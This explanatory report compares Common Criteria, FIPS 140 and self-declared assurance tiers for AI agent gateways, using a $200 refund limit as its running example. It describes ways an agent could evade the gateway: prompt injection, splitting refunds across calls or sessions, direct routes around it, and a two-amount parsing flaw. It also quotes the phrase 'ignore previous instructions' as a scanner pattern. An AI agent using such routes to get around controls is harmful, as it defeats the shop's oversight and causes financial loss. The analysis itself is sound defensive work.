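# Common Criteria levels, FIPS 140 validation and self-declared assurance tiers for AI agent gateways

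## What does an AI agent gateway do, and what does it mean to assure one?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next step and acts through other software, for example to look up an order, send an email or pay out money. An agent gateway is software that sits between the agent and these tools. It allows, changes, refuses or records each of the agent's requests to them, known as tool calls. Several specifications for agent gateways now sort products into assurance tiers. In most cases the tier comes from the vendor itself or from a body whose competence has not been formally recognised.

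Some older computer security labels rely on outside examination. Under Common Criteria, an international standard, laboratories examine security products against stated requirements. Under FIPS 140, a United States standard for cryptographic modules (the hardware or software that encrypts and signs data), a government programme confirms a laboratory's test results. How well a vendor's self-declared tier can substitute for these labels depends on what a gateway does and what assurance adds.

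Agents commonly find and call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol whose maintainers reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). *GATEWAYBENCH* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the rise of gateways to a management problem. Without a gateway, each agent in a large organisation has to keep its own list of server addresses, hold its own credentials and adapt to every change to a tool. A gateway gives agents one address to use instead, which also makes it the obvious place to enforce rules.

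### One refund, from request to receipt

Suppose an online shop's support agent issues refunds through a gateway, and the gateway should refuse any refund above $200. This set-up is ordinary. A sample rule in AWS's announcement *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore adds quality evaluations and policy controls* lets a caller with the role of refund agent use the refund tool only for amounts below $200.

A customer writes that a purchase arrived broken and asks for $450 back. The language model composes a tool call, a structured message that names the refund tool and gives the order number, amount and reason. (The sample call in AWS's *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore* is for a $450 refund on a defective product.) The agent sends the call to the gateway, which reads the caller's role from the accompanying access token and checks the role and amount against its rules. No rule permits the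 $450 refund. AWS customers write their rules in Cedar, a language that denies any request no rule permits, according to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*. The gateway therefore returns an error to the agent and does not pass the call to the refund tool. If the refund had been $150, the gateway would have passed the call on, and the tool would have paid the refund and sent its response back through the gateway.

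The role can be trusted more than the amount. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* points out that the role comes from a token that the model cannot alter, while the amount comes from the model. The model may get the amount wrong by mistake, or it may be manipulated by prompt injection, in which an attacker plants commands in text that the model will read. The rule sits outside the agent so that the amount is still checked in either case. Since July 2026 MCP has required the tool's name to be in a header, so that a gateway can route and authorise calls without opening the body. But the amount of a refund is in the body, so the gateway has to read the whole message to check it.

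Other designs check more. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* (2025), a draft specification, has the gateway check in order whether the tool is banned, whether it is missing from the allowed list, whether it needs someone's approval, and whether the agent has used up its quota of calls. If an error occurs at any point, the gateway must refuse the call. The gateway also scans the tool's response for planted instructions, leaked credentials and personal data before it reaches the agent.

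The gateway also records its decisions. Microsoft requires an entry for every decision, including refusals. An ordinary log entry is easy to edit afterwards, so some designs call for a receipt, which is a signed record of one gateway decision that lets a later check detect any change. Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, an open specification for such systems, wants each receipt to tie together the call, its context, the decision and the outcome. Errico also recommends chaining the log of session context, so that each entry contains a hash of the one before it, a short fingerprint computed from that entry's contents. Editing an old entry then breaks the match with the next one. Because a full receipt includes the outcome, the gateway can finish the receipt for the $150 refund only after the tool has responded.

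### Six claims about the refund gateway

The vendor of this gateway might make six claims about it:

1. Every tool call passes through the gateway.
2. The gateway refuses refunds above the limit.
3. Nobody can alter the records undetected.
4. The gateway detects malicious instructions hidden in text.
5. The gateway withstands a skilled attacker.
6. The gateway's tier means the same as another vendor's.

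These claims would look similar on a product page, but they differ a good deal in what would make them true and in who could check.

Claim 1 depends on the shop's network as much as on the product. Security engineers call the property complete mediation, meaning that every action must pass through the checking component. Errico lists actions that do not pass through a protocol gateway, including direct web requests, raw database connections, access to files on the agent's own machine and shell commands. If the support agent can reach the payment provider's web interface directly, the $200 rule does not apply to requests sent that way. Errico accepts that agent-side code can bypass the gateway unless the network sends all tool traffic through it, and that routing is the customer's responsibility, not the vendor's. Coverage can be partial even within the protocol. AWS applies its rules only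 to MCP tools, and its gateway always allows requests for prompts and resources, the other things an MCP server can offer.

The refund limit is mostly the easiest claim to check, since a tester can send a call for $450 and see whether the gateway blocks it. But the rule that implements a written requirement may not match it exactly. In one of AWS's own examples, the requirement allows refunds of "$500 or less" while the rule permits only amounts below 500, so the gateway would refuse a refund of exactly $500. That mistake only blocks a refund that should be allowed, but a wrong setting could let through one that should be blocked. AWS also lets customers run rules in a mode that only logs the result, and in that mode the $450 refund would go out.

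A bigger gap is that claim 2 is best read as covering single calls, not the total across several. AWS notes that standard Cedar rules evaluate only the current request, so an agent that cannot refund $450 in one call can refund $150 three times. AWS also offers rules that add up amounts over a session, but *Authoring temporal policies* says the sum never carries over to the next session. AWS warns that a similar cap, on the number of calls, is not a security control against a determined caller, who can reset the count by starting a new session. A shop that cares about total losses therefore needs a different claim.

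The word "nobody" makes claim 3 hard to support. Signatures and chained entries can expose an outsider's edit to one receipt. They protect much less against someone who controls both the signing key and the only copy of the log, since that person could write and sign a new, consistent history. Errico's specification assumes sound key management.

Detecting hidden instructions is an open-ended task because attackers can vary their wording. Microsoft's scanner looks for markers that imitate system commands and for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", which an attacker can avoid. A test can measure the detection rate for one collection of attacks, which is useful but weaker than what claim 4 states. The result may also depend on what the customer connects to the gateway. Zheng and colleagues tested seven widely deployed gateways on 524 tasks, some of them attacks, using two language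 models and two sets of agent software. They measured whether attacks succeeded, not whether the gateway detected them. With the stronger model, indirect attacks succeeded far less often on gateways that make the agent search for the tools it needs than on gateways that list every tool at once. Nearly all of that difference came from attacks that inject malicious tools. The effect of a gateway's design also depended strongly on the model and agent software, so a score for one combination may not apply to another.

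Claim 5 concerns the gateway itself rather than the agent. Errico treats the gateway, its store of rules, its keys, and the machines and network it runs on as trusted, and states that a compromise of the system undermines every guarantee. That is a reasonable way to write a specification, but a product can follow it closely while claim 5 remains untested. Testing the claim also requires a scale for "skilled", which Common Criteria provides.

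Unlike the other claims, claim 6 cannot be settled by testing the refund gateway, however thoroughly, because it is equally about the other vendor's product and whoever assigned the two labels.

### Function and assurance

Suppose gateways A and B have identical features. Both refuse the $450 refund in a demonstration, and both write signed receipts. B's vendor has had an outside laboratory study the design and try to get past the limit, but A's vendor has not. A buyer therefore has more reason to believe B's feature list, so B has more assurance. Common Criteria (2022) defines assurance as "grounds for confidence" that a product meets its security functional requirements. A may even be better built, but the buyer has less reason to think so. B gains assurance from the evaluation even if the laboratory finds nothing wrong and the vendor changes no code.

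Under Common Criteria, the owner of something valuable should be able to show that the controls protecting it are sufficient, meaning that they counter the threats if they work as claimed, and correct, meaning that they do work as claimed. For example, the refund limit can correctly cap each call and still be insufficient if an agent splits one refund into three. Many owners lack the expertise or resources to judge either, and they may not want to rely only on the developer's assertions. Common Criteria gives this as the reason to order an evaluation, which is an assessment against defined criteria.

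An evaluation can cover only part of a product. For instance, a vendor could submit only the component that signs receipts. Common Criteria permits this but warns against presenting the evaluation of a part as an evaluation of the whole product.

### Whose word a label carries

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), an international standard last reviewed and confirmed in 2025, defines the general vocabulary for checks of this kind. It sorts assessments by who performs them.

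If vendor A tests its own refund limit, that is a first-party assessment. The same is true if A hires a consultant who works on its behalf and under its control, so "an external expert reviewed our gateway" may describe a self-assessment. A second-party assessment comes from someone with a user's interest in the product, such as the shop running its own trials before it buys. ISO/IEC also counts government purchasers and consumer groups as second parties. A third-party assessor is independent of the supplier and has no user interest in the product. ISO/IEC defines independence as freedom from another's control and impartiality as objectivity about the outcome. A laboratory that no vendor controls may still lack impartiality if it hopes to win the vendor's next contract.

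An assessment produces evidence, and then someone has to put their name to a conclusion. ISO/IEC calls this attestation: the issue of a statement, after a review and a decision, that the product has met the requirements. When the supplier issues the statement, the term is declaration, and a self-declared tier is exactly that. When a third party issues it about a product, the term is certification. For the refund gateway, the various statements would come from these parties:

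| Term | Who gives their word | What they vouch for |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | The vendor | "Our gateway refuses refunds above $200." |
| Evaluation | A laboratory | "We examined this version against these criteria, and here is what we found." |
| Certification | A certification body independent of the vendor | "We reviewed the evaluation, and the gateway meets the requirements." |
| Validation, as FIPS 140 uses the word | A government programme | "We confirm the laboratory's test results for the module that signs the receipts." |
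| Accreditation | An accreditation body | "This laboratory, or this certification body, is competent and impartial for this kind of work." |

Each row adds a new party, and none makes the others redundant. Without certification, the buyer has only the laboratory's opinion, which no one else has reviewed. It is unclear whether a certifier is competent if it has not been accredited. Accreditation assesses the assessors, so it gives a buyer no direct evidence about the $200 limit.

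Two of these words, validation and accreditation, change meaning between standards. In ISO/IEC's vocabulary, validation means confirming that a claim is plausible for a particular intended use, whereas verification means confirming that a claim is true, typically one about past events or results. FIPS 140 uses validation for the government programme's confirmation, as in the table. ISO/IEC uses accreditation for a third party's attestation that an assessment body is competent, impartial and consistent in specific activities. Common Criteria uses it for the administrative decision to let a product operate in its full environment, so calling a gateway "accredited" in that sense refers to its permission to operate, not to the laboratory that examined it.

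When a statement goes out of date, only its issuer can withdraw it, because ISO/IEC defines withdrawal as revocation by the body that issued the statement. If a new release of the gateway breaks the refund limit, a certification body can withdraw its certificate over the vendor's objections, but only the vendor can withdraw its own declaration. An accreditation body's authority doesn't always come from a government. ISO/IEC also allows it to come from contracts, market acceptance or the owner of the scheme, which can be a trade association. A buyer who reads that an accredited body assessed a gateway still needs to know who accredited that body, and for what kind of work.

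## What do today's assurance ladders for agent gateways claim, and who checks?

An assurance ladder is an ordered set of tiers meant to show rising confidence in a product. Vendors of agent gateways can now place themselves on at least four. OSSASAI, at version 0.2.0, is an open security standard for agent systems with levels L1 to L3. AARM, Errico's specification, now belongs to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. OVERT's *Observable Verification Evidence for Runtime Trust* (2026) is a standard for producing evidence that an AI system's controls ran. *Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026) sets rules for admitting or refusing agents' actions, with levels L1 to L5. On all but AARM, a vendor can reach at least the second-highest tier without anyone outside the company having to examine the product.

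### What a vendor has to build

Agent Control Protocol has the simplest rule, basing a product's level on which of the protocol's documents it implements. L1 requires three documents, which cover signatures, permission tokens and a handshake in which an agent proves that it holds its own key. L2 adds risk scoring and revocation, L3 adds single-use execution tokens and an audit ledger, and L4 adds payments, notifications and service discovery. As of version 1.30 (April 2026), nobody could claim L5 because Fernandez had not yet published the documents for that level.

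The payments document, which is directly relevant to the refund gateway, requires each permission token to state a maximum amount and a currency, and its 12 validation steps include checking the limit. A vendor that moves from L3 to L4 therefore has one more control on refunds. This adds a function to the product but no assurance, because the buyer has no new reason to believe that the control works.

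OSSASAI bases its levels on the type of deployment. L1 is for a single operator working on one machine, L2 for a team that reaches the agent over a network, and L3 for public, multi-tenant or regulated use. An algorithm determines the minimum level. Exposure to the public internet is enough to require L3, so a shop needs L3 if customers can reach its support agent from the web.

Each OSSASAI level has a list of mandatory controls, such as strong authentication for administrators, approval gates for risky actions and encrypted connections. The summary table gives 7, 19 and 23 required controls for the three levels, but the lists add up to 7, 17 and 21. The difference comes from two controls, on trust in plugins and on instructions smuggled into an agent's memory, which OSSASAI recommends at L1 but never makes mandatory. Two vendors could therefore both claim L2 in good faith while disagreeing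 about whether they need these two controls, and the one on smuggled instructions matters for a product that reads text from strangers.

AARM's tiers also count functions. Version 1.0 of the specification, Errico's *Autonomous Action Runtime Management* (2026), has nine requirements. A product that meets the first six is AARM Core:

- It intercepts every action before the action runs.
- It keeps track of the session's context.
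- It judges each action against both policy and the agent's stated purpose.
- It can reach any of five decisions: allow, deny, modify, ask a human, or defer.
- It produces tamper-evident receipts.
- It binds each receipt to an agent's identity.

AARM Extended adds tracking of how far an agent has drifted from its original task, export of activity data in a standard format, and tight limits on credentials.

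The refund gateway, as described so far, would fail Core even if it reliably blocked the $450 refund. It lacks some of the five decisions, and its rule checks only the caller's role and the amount, while Errico excludes policies that evaluate an action without considering the agent's intent. Requiring gateways to consider intent may be sensible, since an agent that splits one refund into three would look suspicious only in context. But a shop that only needs to enforce the $200 limit could find that a well-tested simple gateway falls outside AARM, while a barely tested elaborate one is designed to meet Extended.

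### What a vendor can do alone

Every product that complies with Agent Control Protocol must publish its level at a fixed, public web address. The entry also lists the documents implemented and the date of the declaration. Fernandez presents this as a way for a business partner to verify a counterparty's level before dealing with it, but the partner only reads the implementer's own declaration, which may be false. Publication is still somewhat useful because it makes a false claim public and easy to quote later.

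Fernandez also writes that "Conformance requires formal testing," and supplies 73 signed test vectors for the purpose. A test vector is an input with a known right answer. Here 22 are valid and a correct product should accept them, while 51 contain a fault and a correct product should reject them. None of the 73 falls under L2, the level for risk scoring and revocation, although a separate program replays sequences of requests to test risk decisions. The vectors are useful because a customer with access to the product can rerun them and see whether the answers match. Still, the conformance rules name no outside party to do that. (Fernandez has also model-checked the protocol's design, which is a different thing from checking one vendor's product.)

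OSSASAI requires more work from a vendor or operator that assesses itself. At L1 the operator must pass an automated audit script, review the configuration and complete a checklist. At L2 the operator must also verify encryption, session separation and the software's dependencies, publish an evidence package, and recertify every year. OSSASAI recommends an outside assessment at this level but accepts self-assessment. L3 requires an outside assessor, yearly penetration tests and machine-checkable proofs of key security properties.

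Anyone who claims conformance must publish a statement that labels the assessment "self" or "third-party" and can list exceptions. OSSASAI's sample L2 statement lists formal verification, which L2 only recommends, as not yet implemented, with a justification and a target date. A note in the sample says it is valid for a year, but its expiry date is the day of the assessment. OSSASAI's L3 instructions call for the operator to engage a "qualified security assessor" but do not name a body that decides who is qualified.

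### How a product becomes AARM Conformant

Separately from Core and Extended, AARM distinguishes products that someone has reviewed from products that nobody has. A company becomes Aligned by submitting a request on GitHub, and AARM's *Builder Registry* states that this needs no conformance testing. The registry lists more than 50 Aligned companies. One of them advertises "AARM-conformant policy enforcement" in its entry, so even readers of the registry could easily miss the distinction between reviewed and unreviewed products.

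The other status, Conformant, requires a review. *Vanta donates AARM to the Cloud Security Alliance* (Errico, 2026) reports that in April 2026 three of the 42 companies in the registry were Conformant (Noma Security, Runlayer and Formal). It also describes the review process. At first, Errico joined calls with each vendor, asked for evidence on every requirement and wrote up the findings. The calls took half a day and the queue grew, so Vanta, the compliance company where Errico developed AARM, automated the interview.

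A vendor connects to Vanta's server from its own AI client, and an AI agent questions the vendor about each requirement. If the vendor claims to have a control, the agent asks for the policy, the system and the owner. The vendor must support every "yes" with a screenshot or a document, and the server rejects vague evidence. This takes about an hour. The working group then reviews the submission and gives final sign-off. The vendor must also have customers using the product in production, hold a recognised security certification such as SOC 2 Type II or ISO 27001, commit to ongoing benchmarking and take an active part in the AARM community.

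Errico reports that vendors who expected to be close to conformant came away with lists of gaps, so the interview does seem to catch nonconformance. But the vendor picks the screenshots, and in this account no reviewer sends a call to the running gateway. A single $450 request would reveal more about the refund limit than any document, because a screenshot of the rule would look the same if the gateway were only logging violations rather than blocking them.

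AARM's *Conformance Requirements* describes the process under the Cloud Security Alliance. The builder completes a testing protocol, compiles evidence for each requirement, engages with the working group's community, runs the product in production with real agent workloads, and submits the package. A conformance report follows within about 14 days. The interview is not listed as a step, though it may still be part of the testing protocol. The builder runs the tests, and the working group reviews the submitted package.

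How much a reviewer must rely on the builder's own testing depends on the requirement. Resilient Cyber's *AARM and the case for standardizing*, a post by one of the working group's co-chairs, lists pass criteria. One is that anyone can verify a receipt's signature offline. A reviewer with a sample receipt and the public key can check this without trusting the builder. Another is that the gateway has no fail-open mode, meaning it never lets calls through when its policy check breaks. Testing this requires someone to break the policy check and watch what happens. A reviewer who has only the evidence package must take the builder's word that this was done properly.

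### Is that independent verification?

Airia, a gateway vendor, announced in August 2026 that it had achieved AARM conformance, which by its count fewer than 10 platforms worldwide had done. Airia (2026) advertises "independently verified runtime enforcement across every agent, model and tool" and writes that conformance "certifies" that its gateway intercepts every action an agent initiates. Errico also calls the Conformant status "independently verified".

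AARM describes its own conformance more modestly, as "community-verified" with "no proprietary certification body". According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Technical Working Group*, the group drafts the requirements, validates the testing protocol, reviews builders' evidence and runs the registry, and it is open to builders. The people who judge a gateway may therefore include its vendor's competitors or partners, and the applicant has to be active in the same community. The group promises to make its conformance decisions in the open, which should discourage the most blatant favouritism. In ISO/IEC's terms, the review is more than a first-party assessment, because a vendor cannot award itself the status. But it is harder to presume that reviewers are impartial when they work in the same market as the applicant.

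So "independently" is defensible in a weak sense, but "verified" is harder to defend when it covers enforcement across every agent. A vendor's evidence package cannot show that all agent traffic goes through the gateway (claim 1), because that depends on each customer's network. It would be more accurate to announce that a working group had reviewed Airia's evidence and found that it met the specification.

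The Cloud Security Alliance's *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program* already separates self-assessment (Level 1) from third-party audit (Level 2). For Level 2, a cloud provider needs ISO/IEC 27001 certification, a SOC 2 report or a Chinese equivalent. The programme lists AARM among third-party certifications and assurances, not as a STAR level. Each of these comes from "its own governing body", which for AARM is a working group of the Alliance itself.

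AARM may yet move closer to STAR's Level 2. In April 2026 Errico said one goal was for Conformant status to carry "the weight of a CSA-administered audit". The published process is still a review of the builder's package, and the Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM) Working Group* page says members help shape the conformance requirements. *AARM* (2026), the Alliance's post announcing the adoption, called the framework a work in progress and warned against overstating its maturity.

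### A ladder with a cap on self-control

One of OVERT's design principles is that whoever attests to a system's governance must be structurally independent of whoever runs the system. The standard states, "Self-attestation is not compliant." *The OVERT conformance ladder for AI conformity assessment*, documentation from Glacis, a company that builds products to the standard, describes OVERT's four attestation assurance levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4. At AAL-1, the operator declares its controls. At AAL-2, the controls run on live requests. AAL-3 adds a signed receipt for every governed decision, chained so that tampering is detectable. AAL-4 requires that the notary, the service that signs the receipts, run outside the operator's control and that a qualified, structurally independent assessor verify the claim.

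The cap addresses the main weakness in claim 3, that whoever holds both the signing key and the only log can rewrite the records. With an outside notary, the shop no longer holds the key. The notary does not help with a refund that bypassed the gateway, because it never produced a receipt.

Glacis applies the cap to its own runtime product and places it at AAL-3 because a single operator-controlled notary signs its receipts. The tier is self-assigned, but Glacis gives a reason why it is not higher. Glacis labels the lowest tier, AAL-1, "self-attestation". If self-attestation does not comply with OVERT, it is unclear what an AAL-1 product complies with. A buyer who sees "OVERT AAL-1" on a product page could easily take it to mean that the product complies with OVERT.

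### Three measurements in one label

A tier on these ladders can depend on how many controls a product has, how strong the evidence for them is, or how independent the checker is. The table shows what changes at each step, using Glacis's description of the OVERT steps.

| Step | Controls | Evidence | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSSASAI L1 to L2 | From 7 to 19 required | Adds network, session and dependency checks and a published evidence package | No change: self-assessment is enough |
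| OSSASAI L2 to L3 | From 19 to 23 required | Adds formal proofs and yearly penetration tests | An outside assessor becomes mandatory |
| AARM Aligned to Core | From no fixed set to 6 requirements | From none to the builder's test results and documents | From nobody to the working group |
| AARM Core to Extended | From 6 to 9 requirements | Same kind, for three more requirements | No change |
| OVERT AAL-1 to AAL-2 | From declared to running | Signed receipts are optional | No independent party |
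| OVERT AAL-2 to AAL-3 | No change | Signed, chained receipts become mandatory | The operator's own notary |
| OVERT AAL-3 to AAL-4 | No change | Same kind of receipts | Notary and assessor independent of the operator |
| Agent Control Protocol, each step from L1 to L4 | More documents to implement | No change in kind | No change: the implementer declares its own level |

OVERT's steps are the easiest to interpret because each one mainly changes one thing. A buyer who knows the ladder can tell from "AAL-3" that the receipts are signed, but not by anyone independent. In Agent Control Protocol, a higher level always means more functions. OSSASAI's move to L3 adds four controls and an outside assessor at once, so a buyer cannot tell from the label alone how much each contributes to the added confidence.

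Mixing the three can put products in the wrong order. Suppose one vendor pays a good laboratory to attack the seven controls of OSSASAI L1 for a month, and another assesses itself against the L2 list. The second vendor gets the higher level, but the first has better evidence for a buyer who cares about approval gates for refunds, which are among the seven controls. The buyer could see the difference in the published conformance statement, but not in a logo or a line in a procurement spreadsheet.

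### Limiting what a self-test can earn

Two recent proposals keep the measurements apart. Both concern deployed AI systems in general rather than gateways, but their rules carry over.

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a framework for deciding whether to authorise an AI system, uses one scale for the control and another for the independence of whoever produced the evidence. A control is at L0 if it exists, L1 if someone has reviewed its design, and L2 if its measured effectiveness meets thresholds that the evaluator fixed in advance. It reaches L3 only if an independent party has verified that measurement, so a control that only its own team has measured can reach L2 at most. On the independence scale, I0 is the team that built or operates the system, I1 is a separate team in the same reporting line, I2 is an in-house function with its own reporting line, and I3 is an external party with no commercial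 dependence on the outcome.

One of Srivastava's examples of a testable claim is a server-side check that rejects over-limit refunds whatever the model writes, which is nearly the refund gateway's claim 2. Suppose the vendor decides beforehand that the check may fail at most 1% of the time, then sends 299 over-limit requests and sees all of them refused. With no failures in *n* trials, the upper bound on the failure rate at confidence *c* is

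1 − (1 − *c*)^(1/*n*)

With 299 clean trials, the bound at 95% confidence is just under 1%, so the control reaches L2. With 100 clean trials, the bound would be about 3% and the control would stay at L1. To show a failure rate below 0.1%, the vendor would need 2,995 clean trials, and even then it could not reach L3 by itself. The calculation assumes independent trials drawn from the conditions of normal use. An attacker searches for the one request that works, so the bound is weak evidence for claim 5, that the gateway withstands a skilled attacker.

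Srivastava's top level, L3, requires only I2, so a vendor's own internal audit department could raise the refund limit's assurance level to L3. ISO/IEC would still call that a first-party assessment. For controls that guard against severe or irreversible harm, Srivastava requires at least L2 and expects L3. In those cases, the team that built or runs the system cannot be the only source of evidence, and whoever authorises the system cannot be its evaluation owner or business owner.

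The working draft *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels for agents at banks and similar firms. At Level 1, "Asserted", software compiles the institution's documents and settings without running the agent. At Level 2, "Validated", the institution tests its own agent, and the resulting profile is described as "self-reported, self-tested" and may not be presented as independent. At Level 3, "Verified", a qualified independent assessor runs the same tests with the same tool and signs the result.

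The draft also prevents strong evidence on one point from hiding weak evidence on another. A profile gives separate levels to how autonomously the agent works, where it operates, which actions it may take, and which controls contain it. The headline level is the lowest of the four, and all four are shown next to it. If an independent assessor had tested the controls around the refund agent (Level 3), but the shop had only tested the permitted actions itself (Level 2) and merely asserted the other two (Level 1), the headline would be Level 1.

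Hsu and colleagues attach each profile to a deployed system in its particular configuration, so a gateway vendor could not give its customers a finished profile. The shop would hold the profile, and the gateway would be one of the controls in it. That suits claim 1, which depends on the shop's network. Comparisons between institutions, the analogue of claim 6, need a separate flag, which requires an accredited assessor to run the agent in a shared test environment on hidden scenarios that change over time. Without the flag, even a Level 3 profile is not presented as comparable with any other institution's.

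Neither proposal has a track record. Srivastava states that no part of the framework has been empirically validated, and Hsu and colleagues are still asking for comments and have not decided how assessors would qualify. A ladder such as OSSASAI could still adopt their limits on self-testing without changing any of its controls.

OSSASAI currently prints "suggested" Common Criteria evaluation assurance levels (EALs) beside its own levels. The seven EALs specify how deeply a laboratory examines a product. OSSASAI pairs L1 with EAL 1–2, L2 with EAL 3–4 and L3 with EAL 5–6. Since self-assessment is sufficient for L2, a vendor can claim a level paired with EAL 3–4 without any laboratory having examined its gateway. OSSASAI offers the pairing only as guidance and does not claim that an L2 product holds an EAL. Whether the pairing makes sense even as guidance depends on what each EAL requires a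 laboratory to do.

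## What does a Common Criteria evaluation assurance level measure?

An evaluation assurance level (EAL) specifies only how deeply a laboratory examines a product. The product's security requirements are in a separate document, the security target, which usually comes from the vendor. A buyer therefore cannot tell from "EAL4" alone which security requirements the laboratory checked.

### The security target

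*Common Criteria for Information Technology Security Evaluation, Part 1* (2022), published by CCMB, the board that maintains the standard's text, describes the structure of a security target. The target first states the security problem, which consists of the threats, any security policies of the customer's organisation, and assumptions about the product's surroundings. It then lists objectives for the product and for its environment, each traced to the part of the problem it addresses. Functional requirements restate the product's objectives in wording from the standard's catalogue. Assurance requirements, often a whole EAL, specify how evaluators will check the product.

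A much shortened security target for the refund gateway might contain the following:

| Part of the security target | Entry for the refund gateway |
|---|---|
| Target of evaluation (the exact product, version and configuration) | Gateway version 4.1 with its rules in blocking mode, without the agent, the language model or the refund tool |
| Threats | A customer's message manipulates the agent into requesting a refund above $200. Someone with access to stored receipts alters one. |
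| Assumptions | The network sends all the agent's tool calls through the gateway. Administrators are honest and competent. |
| Objectives for the product | Refuse every refund call above $200. Make any change to a receipt detectable. |
| Objectives for the environment | Block every other route from the agent to the payment provider. |
| Functional requirements | An access control rule on role and amount, and signed audit records |
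| Assurance requirements | EAL2 |

The refund limit (claim 2) is a functional requirement here, so the laboratory has to check it. Claim 1, that every tool call passes through the gateway, has become an assumption, which the laboratory would take as given even at EAL7. Claim 4, on detecting hidden instructions, is missing because this vendor left the detector out. A shop that runs the gateway in log-only mode is using a configuration that nobody evaluated.

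A protection profile limits vendors' freedom by setting security requirements for a whole class of products, which many security targets can then adopt. Two gateways with different security targets can both reach EAL2 without having a single functional requirement in common. If they conform to the same profile, a buyer can compare them on its requirements, which is most of what claim 6 needs. But someone has to write the profile first. Jarvis (2004), in *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, observed that profiles had not caught on as their designers probably expected, because they were optional and took a lot of work from groups independent of the vendors.

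### The seven levels

An EAL is a package of assurance components. Each component has a code for its class and family, and a number for its strength. ADV components cover the developer's design evidence, ATE components cover testing, and AVA components cover the search for vulnerabilities. Independent testing, for example, ranges from ATE_IND.1, the weakest form, to ATE_IND.3, the strongest.

The last column of the next table uses attack potential, the Common Criteria measure of the skill, time, knowledge and equipment an attack needs. Its grades, from lowest to highest, are Basic, Enhanced-Basic, Moderate and High. The levels come from CCMB's *Common Criteria for Information Technology Security Evaluation, Part 5* (2022).

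| Level and name | Design evidence | Who tests | Attack potential resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1, functionally tested | Basic description of the interfaces | The laboratory | No grade in the level's description |
| EAL2, structurally tested | Adds a basic design and a description of the security architecture | The developer, then the laboratory, which confirms a sample of the results and runs tests of its own | Basic |
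| EAL3, methodically tested and checked | Adds a fuller interface description and an architectural design | As EAL2, with more complete developer tests | Basic |
| EAL4, methodically designed, tested and reviewed | Adds a complete interface description, a modular design and the source code of the security functions | As EAL3 | Enhanced-Basic |
| EAL5, semi-formally designed and tested | Adds semi-formal descriptions and well-structured code | As EAL4, with developer tests of the modular design | Moderate |
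| EAL6, semi-formally verified design and tested | Adds a formal model of selected security policies and a complete mapping between code and design | As EAL5, with more rigorous coverage | High |
| EAL7, formally verified design and tested | Adds a formal specification and a formal high-level design | The developer, down to the level of the code, then the laboratory, which confirms all the results | High |

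A higher level does not always require resistance to a stronger attacker. EAL3 requires no more resistance than EAL2, and EAL7 no more than EAL6. The independent testing component also remains ATE_IND.2 from EAL2 to EAL6, under which the laboratory works with a sample. Higher levels mostly give the laboratory more evidence to examine, which improves its chance of finding a flaw.

### From EAL1 to EAL2 to EAL4

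Suppose the refund gateway has a hidden flaw. An attacker can get the agent to send a call with two amount fields, the first for $150 and the second for $450. The gateway checks the first, and the refund tool pays the second.

At EAL1 the laboratory receives the gateway as a customer would, with its manuals and a basic description of its interfaces (ADV_FSP.1). Evaluators write their own tests from these (ATE_IND.1), so they would certainly send a plain $450 request to see whether the gateway refuses it. They also search public sources for known weaknesses in similar products and test the gateway for them (AVA_VAN.1, the vulnerability survey). If someone has published the trick with two amounts, they may well try it, but otherwise they would find it only by a lucky guess.

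CCMB intends an EAL1 evaluation to be possible without the developer's help and "for minimal outlay", so in principle a large customer could commission one. The security target can be brief, listing functional requirements without deriving them from threats, so it may not identify the attackers the product is supposed to keep out.

EAL2 needs the vendor's cooperation. The vendor supplies a basic design (ADV_TDS.1) and a description of the security architecture (ADV_ARC.1), including how the gateway keeps its checks from being bypassed. The vendor must also test the gateway (ATE_FUN.1) and show which tests exercise which interfaces (ATE_COV.1). The laboratory confirms a sample of the results and adds its own tests. For the vulnerability analysis (AVA_VAN.2), evaluators now study the design as well as public reports. They would learn from the design that the gateway and the refund tool each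 read the message separately, and an experienced evaluator would ask whether they always read it the same way. According to CCMB, EAL2 should not demand more of the vendor than good commercial practice.

At EAL4, the vendor must describe every interface completely (ADV_FSP.4), break the design down into modules (ADV_TDS.3), and make the source code of all the security functions available (ADV_IMP.1). Evaluators read a subset of the code. If that subset includes the gateway's message parser, they can see that it stops at the first amount. They then use the code to look for vulnerabilities (AVA_VAN.3) and attack the gateway at the Enhanced-Basic grade. The four testing components are the same as at EAL3, and the two evaluations differ mainly in what evaluators have read before they attack.

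Whether evaluators read the parser depends partly on their judgement. Under the evaluation methodology of the time, which Jarvis quotes, they chose which subset to read and were to consider how complex the design was and where it might be ambiguous. If the first sample raised concerns, they were to keep sampling. Two competent laboratories could therefore read different files and reach different results.

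The higher levels also cover how the vendor works. From EAL2 the vendor must show that it delivers the product securely, and from EAL3 that it protects the place where it develops the product. These requirements matter because the laboratory's findings about the original gateway are of little use if an attacker can swap it for a modified copy during delivery.

CCMB calls EAL4 the highest level that is likely to be economical for an existing product line. A vendor that wants EAL5 has probably planned for it from the start.

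### What formal methods add

Up to EAL4, the developer can describe the design in ordinary prose. EAL5 requires semi-formal descriptions, which use a restricted notation with defined meanings, such as state diagrams. Formal descriptions use mathematical logic, so people or software can prove statements about them.

EAL6 introduces a formal model of selected security policies (ADV_SPM.1). For the refund gateway, the central statement of such a model might be:

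for every call *c*, if *c* is a refund and the gateway forwards *c*, then role(*c*) = refund agent and amount(*c*) ≤ 200

A proof covers every call that the model can represent, which makes it a much stronger result than testing a thousand amounts. But if the model gives each call exactly one amount, it cannot represent the call with two amount fields, and the proof succeeds even though the flaw remains. The proved statement also does not rule out three refunds of $150, since each call satisfies it separately.

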